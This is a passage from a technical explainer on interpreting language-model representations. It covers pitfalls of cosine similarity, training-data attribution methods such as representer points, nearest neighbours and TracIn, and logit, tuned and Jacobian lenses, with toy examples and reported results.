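Cosine similarity also has problems within a single trained model. One is that the vectors may all point in roughly the same direction. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* reports that internal vectors share a dominant direction, so even texts with unrelated meanings have a high cosine similarity. With the atomic inner product, the angles between vectors were instead centred close to 90 degrees across model families and layers.

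We can reproduce the effect by adding a third number to every vector in the toy model: 10 for the final-layer vectors and 0 for the unembedding vectors. This leaves every logit unchanged, but it raises the cosine between France and Italy from 0.6 to 0.98, and the cosine between France and the text about pets from −0.6 to 0.92. Someone who saw only the 0.92 might conclude that the model treats the France and pets texts almost identically, even though one makes "Paris" likely and the other makes "dog" likely.

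A high cosine is evidence of similarity only once we know what cosines are normal for that model. A simple check is to compare it with the cosines of randomly chosen pairs. Subtracting the average vector before computing the cosines removes the part that all texts share.

Subtracting the average doesn't help if the vectors contain a large number that varies between texts. Suppose the third number is 10 for texts that start with an upper-case letter and −10 for the rest, like the marker in the earlier example. The cosine between "The capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is" would be −0.92, because the marker supplies about 95% of each vector's squared length. The nearest neighbours of any text would be texts whose first letter has the same case, although the marker has no effect on the head's output.

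Real models can have dimensions like this. Timkey and van Schijndel reported in 2021 that one to three dimensions often dominated cosine similarity in the transformer language models they studied, and that these were not the dimensions that mattered most to the models' behaviour. Dividing each dimension by its standard deviation reduces the effect, but the predictions don't determine this choice of scale either.

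### Training that groups texts by their next word

Closeness between final-layer vectors, if it means anything, may mean only that the model makes similar next-token predictions from them. Training pushes the vector at the predicting position towards the unembedding vector of the correct next token and away from those of other tokens. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) therefore argues that when sentences are represented by averages of these vectors, similarity between the averages reflects next-token prediction rather than meaning. In its tests, final-layer vectors predicted the next token 15 to 20 percentage points more accurately than an alternative built from the values inside attention blocks. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" might have similar vectors because "Paris" is a likely next token for both. Two paraphrases might have very different vectors if they break off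 at different points.

In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied how this grouping develops. They trained small transformers on artificial languages in which every text had exactly one correct next word. In the simplest language, each text consisted of an identification number, a shade of a colour and a variety of a shape. For example, the correct answer for "768 Dark_Red Small_Circle" was "Red_Circle". There were 800 texts and eight answers. Nothing in the answers themselves indicated that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

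Early in training, the last-layer vectors nevertheless reflected these similarities. After 30 passes through the data, texts that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than texts that shared neither. After 10,000 passes, this pattern had weakened. The vectors for texts with the same answer had moved closer together, and the groups were becoming equally far from one another. The same happened in all three artificial languages, and the late stage was clearest in the larger models.

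In a model at this late stage, a plot of the final-layer vectors would show eight neat clusters, and the distances between them would contain almost no information about colour or shape. The model may still have represented these properties in earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues found that grouping by answer was generally strongest near the prediction head, while grouping by meaning could remain visible earlier.

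Large language models probably don't go this far. These small models went through the same 800 texts thousands of times and could fit them perfectly. Ordinary language also allows several continuations of the same text. For example, "San Francisco is famous for its" might continue with "beaches" or "restaurants". Zhao and colleagues cite work showing that shared continuations like these draw related texts together.

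Nikolaou and colleagues provide direct evidence that larger models keep some differences between texts with the same next word. They wrote pairs of translation and arithmetic prompts that had the same answer and differed only in their separators, such as an arrow instead of a colon. For the translation prompts, the closest last-layer vectors were 4.2 apart in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.3 apart in Mistral-7B and 17.3 apart in Phi-4-mini. None of the models merged the prompts. But we can't conclude that Phi distinguishes them more sharply than Llama, because each model's vectors have their own scale, and the prompts' vectors may differ in directions that have little effect on the answer.

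## Explaining a prediction by similar training examples

A developer who wants to know why a classifier marked an email as spam can look for similar emails in its training data. Such an explanation can make three different claims about a training email:

- **Similarity:** its final-layer vector is close to the new email's vector.
- **Influence:** training on it changed the weights in a way that affects this prediction.
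- **Removal:** a model trained without it would make a different prediction.

None of these claims guarantees the others. An email that arrived after training can be very similar to the new one, but it can't have influenced the weights. If the training data contain fifty copies of the same scam, every copy influenced the weights, but deleting one would probably change nothing. Even similarity depends on the choice of distance measure, which the model's predictions don't determine.

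### The representer method

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that under certain conditions a classifier's logit is a sum of contributions from its training examples. The formula is simplest for a spam classifier whose head has a single weight vector w, so that its score for an email is the log-odds of spam. Suppose training minimises the average loss over n emails plus a penalty of λ times the squared length of w, known as an L2 penalty. At a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, the pull of the examples on w exactly balances the pull of the penalty:

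2λw = (1/n) Σ_i (y_i − p_i) h_i

Here h_i is the final-layer vector of training email i, y_i is 1 for spam and 0 otherwise, and p_i is the model's probability that the email is spam. Dividing by 2λ and taking the dot product with a new email's vector h_t gives the representer formula:

log-odds of spam = Σ_i α_i (h_i·h_t), where α_i = (y_i − p_i) / (2λn)

A training email therefore contributes a lot if its vector has a large dot product with the new email's vector and the model still fits the training email badly.

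Suppose there are three training emails, 2λn = 0.637, and training ends with w = (1.10, 0). The new email has the vector (2, 0).

| Training email | Label | Vector | p_i | α_i | Dot product | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | spam | (2, 0) | 0.90 | 0.16 | 4 | 0.63 |
| B | spam | (1, 1) | 0.75 | 0.39 | 2 | 0.78 |
| C | not spam | (−1, 1) | 0.25 | −0.39 | −2 | 0.78 |

Apart from rounding, the contributions add up to the model's log-odds of 2.20, which is a probability of 0.90. Email A has the same vector as the new email, yet it contributes the least because the model fits it well. Email C isn't spam, but it supports the spam prediction because its vector points away from the new email's vector.

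As with the sums over components, being exact doesn't make this sum an explanation. The head's weight vector is also 0.55 times the vector of email A, so another exact sum would attribute the prediction entirely to A. The representer weights are preferable because they come from the balance of forces at the end of training. But they describe only that final balance, so an email that changed the model's weights a lot early in training, and that the model now fits perfectly, has a representer weight close to zero.

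### What the formula requires of a model

The head must be linear, its training must include the penalty, and training must reach a stationary point with high precision. Training of large language models usually stops well before that point. Every token they are trained to predict counts as a training example, so the sum for one logit could have trillions of terms. In a model with tied weights, such as GPT-2, the input embeddings add further terms to the balance.

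For a model that doesn't meet the conditions, Yeh, Kim and colleagues refit the head, with the penalty, to imitate the original model's outputs. On a network that classifies small images, refitting took less than a minute, and the new outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original ones. However, the targets y_i are then the original model's outputs instead of the true labels. The weights therefore measure how much each example contributes to the refitted head, which may differ from how much it contributed to the original.

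The method also ignores how training examples shaped the earlier layers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) contrasts it with influence functions, which can use the entire model to estimate how removing an example would change the loss. If the earlier layers learned to recognise a type of scam from email B, the representer formula does not include that contribution.

The results can still help find faults in the training data. In one test, an image classifier mistook 12 photos of antelopes for deer. For all 12, the training images that counted most strongly against "antelope" included the same four photos of antelopes mislabeled as other animals, such as zebras. Correcting those labels and retraining would test whether the wrong labels caused the mistakes.

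### Nearest neighbours and their vote

Nearest-neighbour explanations need no penalty or stationary point. Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, stored BERT's final-layer [CLS] vector for every training text. They rescaled each dimension by its mean and standard deviation, then found the k training texts closest to a new text. Each neighbour votes for its own label with the weight

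exp(−d_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−d_j/T)

where d_i is its squared distance from the new text, T controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and the sum runs over the k neighbours. In the toy example, without rescaling and with T = 1, email A gets 88% of the vote, B gets 12% and C almost nothing. The representer formula gave A the smallest contribution, so the two methods would show the developer different emails as the main reason.

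A basic check is whether the neighbours' vote matches the model's prediction. If the neighbours vote "not spam" and the model predicts "spam", they can't explain the prediction. *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method* (Yadav and Chaudhuri, 2021) ran this check on two image classifiers, using only the nearest neighbour. In the last layer, the neighbour's label matched the classifier's prediction for 99.8% of handwritten digits and 88.1% of CIFAR-10 images. In the first layer, the figures were 96.2% and 32.8%.

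High agreement in the last layer is expected because training pushes examples with the same answer together. It is also a weak test of an explanation, since any other training example with the same label would agree just as well.

Disagreement between a prediction and the nearest neighbour's label may be more informative. Rajani and colleagues gave wrong labels to 10% of a set of 1,666 sentence pairs, then looked for such disagreements in BERT's predictions. Of the training pairs flagged this way, 84% were mislabelled, and these were 73% of all the mislabelled pairs.

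Neighbours can also suggest what a model has wrongly learned. BERT had to judge whether "A man's feet are not touching the ground" follows from a sentence about a man in a white shirt and an orange shirt who jumped into the air. It wrongly answered "contradiction", and the nearest training examples were contradictions that mentioned colours. This suggested that BERT had learned to associate colour words with contradiction. A separate method, which scores input words, supported this by showing that the colour words had affected the answer.

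### Which similarity measures pass basic checks

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed three minimal tests for a similarity measure. The first compares a trained model with a randomly initialised one. If the measure ranks the training examples in much the same order for both, the ranking depends little on what the model learned. The second checks whether the most similar training example has the class that the model predicted. The third involves merging the original classes at random into two large ones, training a model on those, and checking whether the most similar training example comes from the same original class as the test example.

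They ran the tests on images, text and tables of data, with 500 test examples at a time. The table gives average success rates.

| Measure | Depends on the trained model | Same class | Same original class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of the raw inputs | No | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Distance between final-layer vectors | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine of final-layer vectors | Yes | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Dot product of final-layer vectors | Not reliably | 0.579 | 0.284 |
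| Influence functions | Yes | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The dot product did badly because it favours long vectors. In the toy example, a training email at (10, 10) would have a dot product of 20 with the new email. That is five times the dot product for A, even though A's vector is identical to the new email's. The representer formula uses the same dot product, but its weights may reduce the problem if the model fits the examples with long vectors well.

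Hanawa and colleagues recommend the cosine of the loss gradients, which measures how similarly two examples would change the weights. It scores almost perfectly at matching classes, but partly because the gradient depends on the label as well as the input. The cosine between final-layer embeddings found the right original class barely more often than a comparison of the raw inputs did. This fits the earlier finding that the last layer can lose distinctions that aren't needed for the answer.

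Of the three tests, only the comparison with a random model concerns faithfulness. Hanawa and colleagues designed the two class tests to measure plausibility. None of the tests involves retraining a model without the chosen examples.

### Removing the neighbours and retraining

A training example's contribution in the representer formula doesn't predict the effect of removing it, even in the toy case. If we delete email A and refit the head, keeping 2λn at 0.637, the log-odds for the new email fall from 2.20 to 1.81. This drop of 0.39 is smaller than A's contribution of 0.63 because the contributions of B and C each rise from 0.78 to 0.90. The calculation also keeps the final-layer vectors fixed, whereas full retraining can change the internal vectors too, as *Prototype Language Models* (2026) points out.

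Rajani and colleagues removed the 10% of the 1,666 training pairs that appeared most often as neighbours and retrained BERT. Performance fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed random pairs. This suggests that examples which are often neighbours matter for overall performance. They draw the stronger conclusion that a prediction is closely tied to its neighbours, but they didn't remove a particular text's neighbours and check whether its prediction changed.

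For each of 500 images per dataset, Yadav and Chaudhuri removed the image's 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 nearest neighbours from the training data and retrained the network from scratch. For handwritten digits, at most 1% of the predictions changed. For CIFAR-10, 21.2% changed after the removal of one neighbour and 19.5% after the removal of twenty. If the neighbours were responsible for the predictions, removing more of them should have changed more predictions. Many of the changes were probably due to chance differences between training runs, and retraining on the full data would have shown how many. Removing examples chosen by influence functions had a similar effect, though these were chosen from only 1,000 training images.

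### Last-layer influence scores

Other methods estimate influence from gradients. TracIn, one of the simplest, takes the dot product of two loss gradients, one for the training example and one for the test example, and adds up the results from several points during training. A large positive total suggests that learning the training example also reduced the loss on the test example. To save computation, people often use only the last layer's weights. For a linear head, the dot product then splits into two factors:

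(r_i·r_t) × (h_i·h_t)

where r lists the errors in the predicted probabilities, one for each class. A last-layer influence score is therefore the similarity of two final-layer vectors, adjusted for how the model's errors on the two examples compare.

*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) argues that these scores are misleading for language models. Almost every training example uses the last layer's weights, so many examples push the same weight in opposite directions. If one example pushes a weight up by 5 and another pushes it down by 5, both look influential even though the weight hasn't changed overall. The paper calls this the cancellation effect and proposes applying TracIn to the input embeddings instead, where an example affects only the embeddings of the words it contains.

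To test this, they fine-tuned a small BERT model on 50,000 comments, some of them toxic. For each of 40 test comments, they removed the 10 to 100 training comments that a method ranked as most supportive, retrained the model ten times, and measured the change in its score for the correct class. A more negative change means the method found examples that mattered more. They ran similar tests on news topics and with RoBERTa.

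| Method | Toxicity, BERT | News, BERT | Toxicity, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence functions, last layer | −0.008 | −0.018 | −0.011 |
| Representer method | −0.008 | −0.016 | −0.004 |
| TracIn, last layer | −0.013 | −0.021 | 0.001 |
| Word overlap, adjusted for errors | −0.067 | −0.090 | −0.001 |
| TracIn, input embeddings | −0.100 | −0.166 | −0.030 |

Removing the training examples that the last-layer methods chose barely changed the predictions. With BERT, even a method that replaced final-layer similarity with word overlap did several times better. This is strong evidence against using last-layer scores to predict the effect of removal, at least for these classifiers. Yeh, Taly and colleagues note that the result may not hold for models that generate text or models in which only the last layer is fine-tuned.

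### Tests on newer models

The explanation for this result now looks doubtful. Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, added wrong labels to eight language datasets and fine-tuned four models, including Mistral 7B. They then removed the 30% of training examples with the lowest influence scores and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a layer had little or no correlation with how well its scores worked. Early and middle attention layers often did best, while the classification head was usually the worst.

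The head's poor results were partly due to how the team combined the scores. When the team averaged the scores over the validation examples, TracIn on Mistral's head ranked 12th among the combinations of method and layer. It rose to joint first when each validation example instead voted for the training examples to remove. Last-layer scores may therefore contain useful information that averaging hides. For the Llama model, no averaged scores beat removing examples at random. The test only measured how well the scores clean up a dataset, which is easier than explaining one prediction.

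In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value, so they knew which documents could have taught the model each fact. They then tested whether methods for explaining next-token predictions could find those documents from a question in a new format. Similarity between final-layer vectors at the last token did poorly in every setting. One likely reason is that this vector mainly serves to predict the next token, and the text that follows the end of a document has little to do with the answer to the question.

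Most gradient methods also did badly at first, even though they used more than the last layer. A method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when each fact appeared in one document, but less than 10% when each fact appeared in 50. BM25, a standard search formula that only compares words, did well throughout, partly because the invented facts contained distinctive names.

Yu and colleagues traced part of the problem to the usual training loss, whose gradient includes the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct token. If the model predicts a token with 99% confidence, this factor multiplies the token's gradient by 0.01, even if the token states the relevant fact. The same factor gave email A its small weight in the representer formula. Replacing the loss with the log-odds of the correct token against all others removes the factor. In one setting, making this change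 and counting only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised the share of the right documents found by a simple gradient dot product from 1% to 100%.

The change to log-odds also helped in a removal test on real facts. Removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model reduced its accuracy on the facts by 40% with the log-odds version, compared with 8% with the original. So training examples can explain some predictions in the strong sense that removing them changes the answer, but the methods that found these examples used gradients from many layers.

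*Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) found that gradient similarity depends on the answer's format rather than the task's content, so two multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects might appear to influence each other. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods on seven models and five tasks. Methods that used different kinds of information, such as gradients, internal vectors or shared words, agreed only weakly about which training documents mattered. A list of influential documents is therefore of little use without the name of the method that produced it.

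Retraining the model without the chosen examples would show whether removing them changes the prediction. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) treats this as the true definition of influence, but retraining takes too much compute for most large models. The paper mostly relies on a less demanding test, which measures how much the chosen examples add to the probability of the model's output. The results may differ from those of retraining, since a fiftieth copy of a scam could still strengthen a prediction that the model would make without it.

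Developers who can't run either test can still make the weaker claim. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) built Steerling-8B, which they describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* as tracing its output to training data. In the workflow they propose, a developer retrieves training data similar to a faulty output. Without a removal test, such a match is evidence only of similarity.

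## What earlier layers show that the final layer does not

A model that completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8" may have first worked out that the animal is a spider and then recalled how many legs spiders have. Or it may have learned from similar sentences to predict "8" when "legs" and "webs" appear together, without representing a spider. In both cases, the final-layer vector at "is" gives "8" a high probability. To find out which happened, we have to look at what the model computed in earlier layers.

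### Different routes to the same vector

Suppose two toy models share a prediction head. Each has two layers, starts from a vector of zeros and has no final normalisation. For "The capital of France is", the first model's layers add (2, 0) and then (0, 1), so it determines that the next word is a city before it determines that the city is French. The second model's layers add the same vectors in reverse order. Both models end with (2, 1) and give Paris a probability of 0.73.

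Everything we can calculate from (2, 1) and the head is the same for both models. Direct logit attribution would show that the preference for Paris over Rome came from a different layer in each model, but only because it uses each layer's output as well as the total. It wouldn't show why the layer produced that output.

Two prompts can also bring a single model to nearly the same final-layer vector. "The capital of France is" and "The Eiffel Tower is in" might do this, although the model has to use different facts to reach "Paris". Different texts almost never produce identical vectors, so someone with the model's weights could in principle recover the text from the vector and run the model again. But the explanation would then come from the earlier layers of the new run.

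### Applying the prediction head early

The simplest way to read an earlier layer is to treat it as the last one. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the final normalisation and the prediction head to the vector h_ℓ after layer ℓ:

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(h_ℓ)

Here W_U is the matrix of unembedding vectors. Without normalisation, the first toy model's vector after one layer, (2, 0), gives Paris and Rome a logit of 2 each. The second model's vector, (0, 1), gives Paris a logit of 1 and Rome a logit of 0. The lens therefore gives different logits for the two routes, although the final vectors are identical.

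Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, applied the logit lens to a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. It ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 vector at "Tower", which suggested what the vector contained. When they copied that vector into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

The logit lens assumes that earlier layers use the same coordinates as the last one. This is often wrong, especially in early layers, where its top words can be meaningless fragments. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to fix this by learning a correction for each layer:

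logits at layer ℓ = W_U · norm((I + A_ℓ) h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves the vector unchanged, A_ℓ is a learned matrix, and b_ℓ is a learned constant vector. Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to make the tuned lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. If both are zero, the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

The tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it can hide intermediate steps. If a vector represents "Mars" and the model will eventually answer "red", the lens matches the output better by showing "red" than "Mars".

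### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic published the Jacobian lens in July 2026. It also applies a matrix before the head, but the matrix comes from measuring influence, not from training a predictor. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, define it as

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

logits at layer ℓ = W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

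The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the final vector at position t′ changes when each number in the layer-ℓ vector at position t changes slightly. The average covers 1,000 texts, every position t in them, and every t′ at or after t. Because the average includes later positions, a word can rank highly if the vector generally makes the model more likely to say it at some point, even if the model isn't about to say it.

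Suppose the toy model's vector at an early layer is (−2, 1). The logit lens, again without normalisation, decodes this as "dog", with a logit of 2. Suppose also that raising the first number by 0.1 at this layer usually lowers the first number of the final vector by 0.1, while the second number passes through unchanged. Then J_ℓ turns (−2, 1) into (2, 1), and the Jacobian lens decodes it as "Paris".

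Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a question with "Mars" as an intermediate step and "red" as the answer. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successively higher layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but fragments such as "vah" in the layers below. The tuned lens showed "red" from just over a third of the way up.

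They also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate word. The Jacobian lens detected that word most reliably in every set, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two-step questions. On those questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token through most of the layers, as we'd expect, since it isn't designed to do that.

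Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) refined this method because some positions contribute very noisy Jacobians to the average. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's vectors into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines these with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It found intermediate steps more reliably in their tests, but they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

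### Testing the two-step question

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens on the question about the animal that spins webs. In the middle layers it showed "spider", which is in neither the prompt nor the answer. This alone doesn't prove that the model used the idea of a spider to reach "8".

To test that, they swapped "spider" and "ant" inside the model. The lens gives each word a direction at each layer. At every position, they measured how much of the vector lay along each of the two directions and swapped the amounts, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. The model's top answer changed from "8" to "6", the number of legs on an ant. If the model had gone straight from "legs" and "webs" to "8", the swap should have had little effect.

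When the test was repeated on 50 two-step questions, the swap produced the answer that fitted the new intermediate word in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. In the remaining trials, the model may have computed its answer another way, or the lens's direction may have missed part of how the model represented the word.

The direction for "spider" could contain a little of "8", in which case the swap would simply insert part of the new answer. To check, the team also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. Swaps of the intermediate word took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer, so the model seems to have used that word before it had computed the answer.

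In the last few layers, the top words are usually the model's next output. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently working out 3² − 2. At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the lens showed "arithmetic", then "nine", then "seven" at progressively later layers. In the final layers it showed "edly", the rest of the word. Anyone who scored the final-layer vector against the vocabulary would see "edly" at the top and nothing about the calculation.

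Earlier layers can also show the order of the steps. For "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21 first about 70% of the way through Opus 4.5's layers, and 42 a little later. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers.

### Descriptions in sentences

A lens can only return a list of tokens, but a natural language autoencoder turns a vector into a few paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). One language model, the verbaliser, writes a description of the vector, and a second, the reconstructor, predicts the vector from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the predicted vector as close as possible to the original.

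The autoencoders in the paper recover 60% to 80% of the variance in vectors from one layer, somewhere between the middle and the end of the model. Always guessing the average vector would recover 0%.

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description of the vector at the end of this line mentioned a rabbit, and the model ended the next line with "rabbit". The team replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese" in the description. They rebuilt one vector from the original description and another from the edited one, and added the difference to the model's own vector. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the description had captured something that influenced a word the model had not yet written.

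Descriptions can also be false. A description of a text about a historical dynasty might include a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the general theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. These errors can occur even when reconstruction is good, because the reconstructor may learn to recover the right vector from a description with wrong details.

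### When the answer appears

If the middle layers contain intermediate steps, when does the answer emerge? Lombardo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each layer, they found the directions in which the learned correction was strongest and measured how similar these directions were from one layer to the next. The similarity rose, levelled off and then fell, dividing the layers into three phases.

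| Phase | Average share of layers | Tuned lens ranks the model's final choice first | Logit lens ranks it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeding | 20% | 20%, rising to 35% | About 1% |
| Hoisting | 59% | Rising to about 56% | 3–10% |
| Convergence | 21% | Higher still | 30–50% |

In their interpretation, the model first represents several candidates at once, then strengthens one relative to the others, and finally converts it into a form that the prediction head can use. Layer updates become up to ten times larger in the last phase. In deeper models, most of the extra layers belong to the middle phase.

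This account is plausible, but the figures for the first phase may overstate how much the model has worked out by then. A tuned lens is itself trained, so it can learn to guess common words. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b_ℓ, which is the same for every text. Lombardo and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational.

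In multiple-choice questions, the answer seems to appear much more suddenly. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) applied the logit lens to the position where a model chooses between A, B, C and D. It looked for the layer at which the model's eventual choice rises most sharply in the ranking. The table gives accuracy on 100 common-sense questions.

| Model | Layer with the sharpest rise | Just before | At that layer | Final layer |
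|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

Qwen's layer was the same on all four sets of questions, and fine-tuning did not change it. Llama's was layer 18 on three sets and layer 23 on the fourth, a set of graduate-level questions. On that set, Llama's accuracy fell from 41% at layer 23 to 32% at the final layer, so the later layers may have replaced some right answers with wrong ones. With only 100 questions, the drop could also be due to chance.

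Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal conclude that the model commits to its answer at this layer. A more cautious reading is that the answer becomes visible to the logit lens there. The model might have selected "whale" several layers earlier and only then matched it to option B. Swapping one option's representation for another's before and after the jump would help distinguish these possibilities, but they ran no such intervention.

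### Right counts and wrong answers

Information in earlier layers can also contradict the output. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models how many times a letter occurs in a word, such as the number of p's in "apple". The right answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models did little better than the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma models nearly always answered "1", while the Llama models' answers were close to random.

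However, the correct count was present in the vector at the word's last token, where linear probes recovered it with over 80% accuracy in most layers. The probes worked on words that weren't in their training data, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. Part of the problem seems to be in moving the count to the position where the model predicts its answer, because the probes always scored below 80% there in Qwen2.5-3B.

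The team attributes the rest to the last layers. They used the logit lens to track the gap in probability between the model's wrong answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the last layer's attention heads widened this gap by about 9 percentage points, and its feed-forward block widened it by about another 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last feed-forward block alone widened it by about 7.5 points. Larger versions and versions trained to follow instructions showed a similar pattern.

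Datta and colleagues conclude that the models often compute the right answer and then suppress it. The probes support only part of this, since a probe can read a count that the model may not have used to prepare its answer. The measurements of the gap between the right and wrong answers also come only from questions that the models got wrong. On these questions the wrong answer must be ahead by the end, so some layers have to widen the gap even if the right answer never led.

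Activation patching gives some causal support. The team took the output of one attention head in Qwen's last layer from a run on the original question and put it into a run on an altered one. This moved the model further from the original question's answer, which suggests that the head works against the right answer, though the test covered only one head. It seems safest to say that the models had the count available but didn't use it, and that in some cases the last layers made matters worse.

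The final-layer vector for one of these wrong answers would show exactly how strongly the model preferred "1" to "2", but not whether the model had failed to represent the right count or had represented it and not used it. This matters to a developer because the two faults probably need different fixes.

### How much reaches the final logits

The last layers still keep a surprising amount of information that the answer doesn't need. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed pictures to three models that process both images and text. They asked questions such as "Is there a blue cylinder in the image? Reply in one word", then trained probes to recover other details of the picture from the logits for that one word.

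The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on computer-generated scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The target is the object in the question.

| What the probe could read | Colour of the target (accuracy) | Size of the target (accuracy) | Number of other objects (average error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| Logits of "Yes" and "No" | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| The top 30 to 40 logits | 0.84 | 0.73 | 1.51 |
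| 15 times as many logits | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| The whole vector, at the best layer | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 |

Some of the questions mentioned the target's colour, which makes it less surprising that the probes could recover it from the logits. But the probes could also recover properties that the question didn't mention, though less accurately. Even with only the 20 highest logits, which some companies release to users, the probes did better than chance on many details. This is a privacy risk, because someone could learn things about an image that the one-word answer was not meant to reveal.

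As we saw in the toy model, the logits and the unembedding vectors together determine z, so a full list of logits contains all the information in z. The experiment shows that a few dozen logits can be enough to recover some details.

These results are compatible with the lens readings because a lens lists only the words with the highest scores, while a probe can use tiny differences among the scores of words that the model would never choose. A trained probe might still recover "seven" after it disappears from the top of the list in the final layers.

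The probes could recover the target's size from the logits, but as with any probe, this does not show that the model used the size to answer. They could recover very little about size from the logits of "Yes" and "No", the only two that affect the choice between those words. Most of the information they recovered came from the logits of other words.

A model may also have used information that is hard to recover from its final output. To answer a question about a blue cylinder correctly in a scene with cylinders of several colours, a model has to take colour into account. But a probe can hardly recover the colour from the logits of "Yes" and "No", because the model has reduced the comparison to a single answer. Whether information can be read from the final output is therefore weak evidence of whether the model used it.

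### Why the lenses are not an answer key

Disagreement with a lens does not prove that an explanation based on the final layer is wrong. If the Jacobian lens shows "spider" and another method attributes the answer "8" mainly to the word "legs", the other method could still be right, because lenses make errors and do not always agree with one another. For the question about Mars, the tuned lens alone would have suggested that the model went straight to "red". The main reason to prefer the Jacobian lens is that swapping its directions changes the answers more reliably.

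Even so, the Jacobian lens gives an incomplete picture. It has one direction for each token in the vocabulary, so a concept without a single-token name may appear only as a fragment, such as "black" for "blackmail". A reading that contains "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the model relates them. Some readings make no sense. Those in the first third of the layers are noisy, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether the model has no suitable representations there or the lens can't read them. They also estimate that the words active at any one time account for at most 10% of the variance in the vectors.

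Most of the published evidence comes from Anthropic's own models, and outside checks have had mixed results. Invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model, but *J-Lens*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a failed replication on GPT-2. Gurnee and colleagues studied much larger models than GPT-2 and say they don't know how their results depend on model size.

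The logit lens has similar limits. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers may overwrite the top word it shows at a given layer, and that information the model relies on may never rank first. In a workshop they ran, a philosophy student gave a model the pattern "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several intermediate layers ranked "steward" highly, but the final layer's top prediction was "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The student was unsure how to draw firm conclusions from this, and one prompt can't show whether "steward" influenced the answer.

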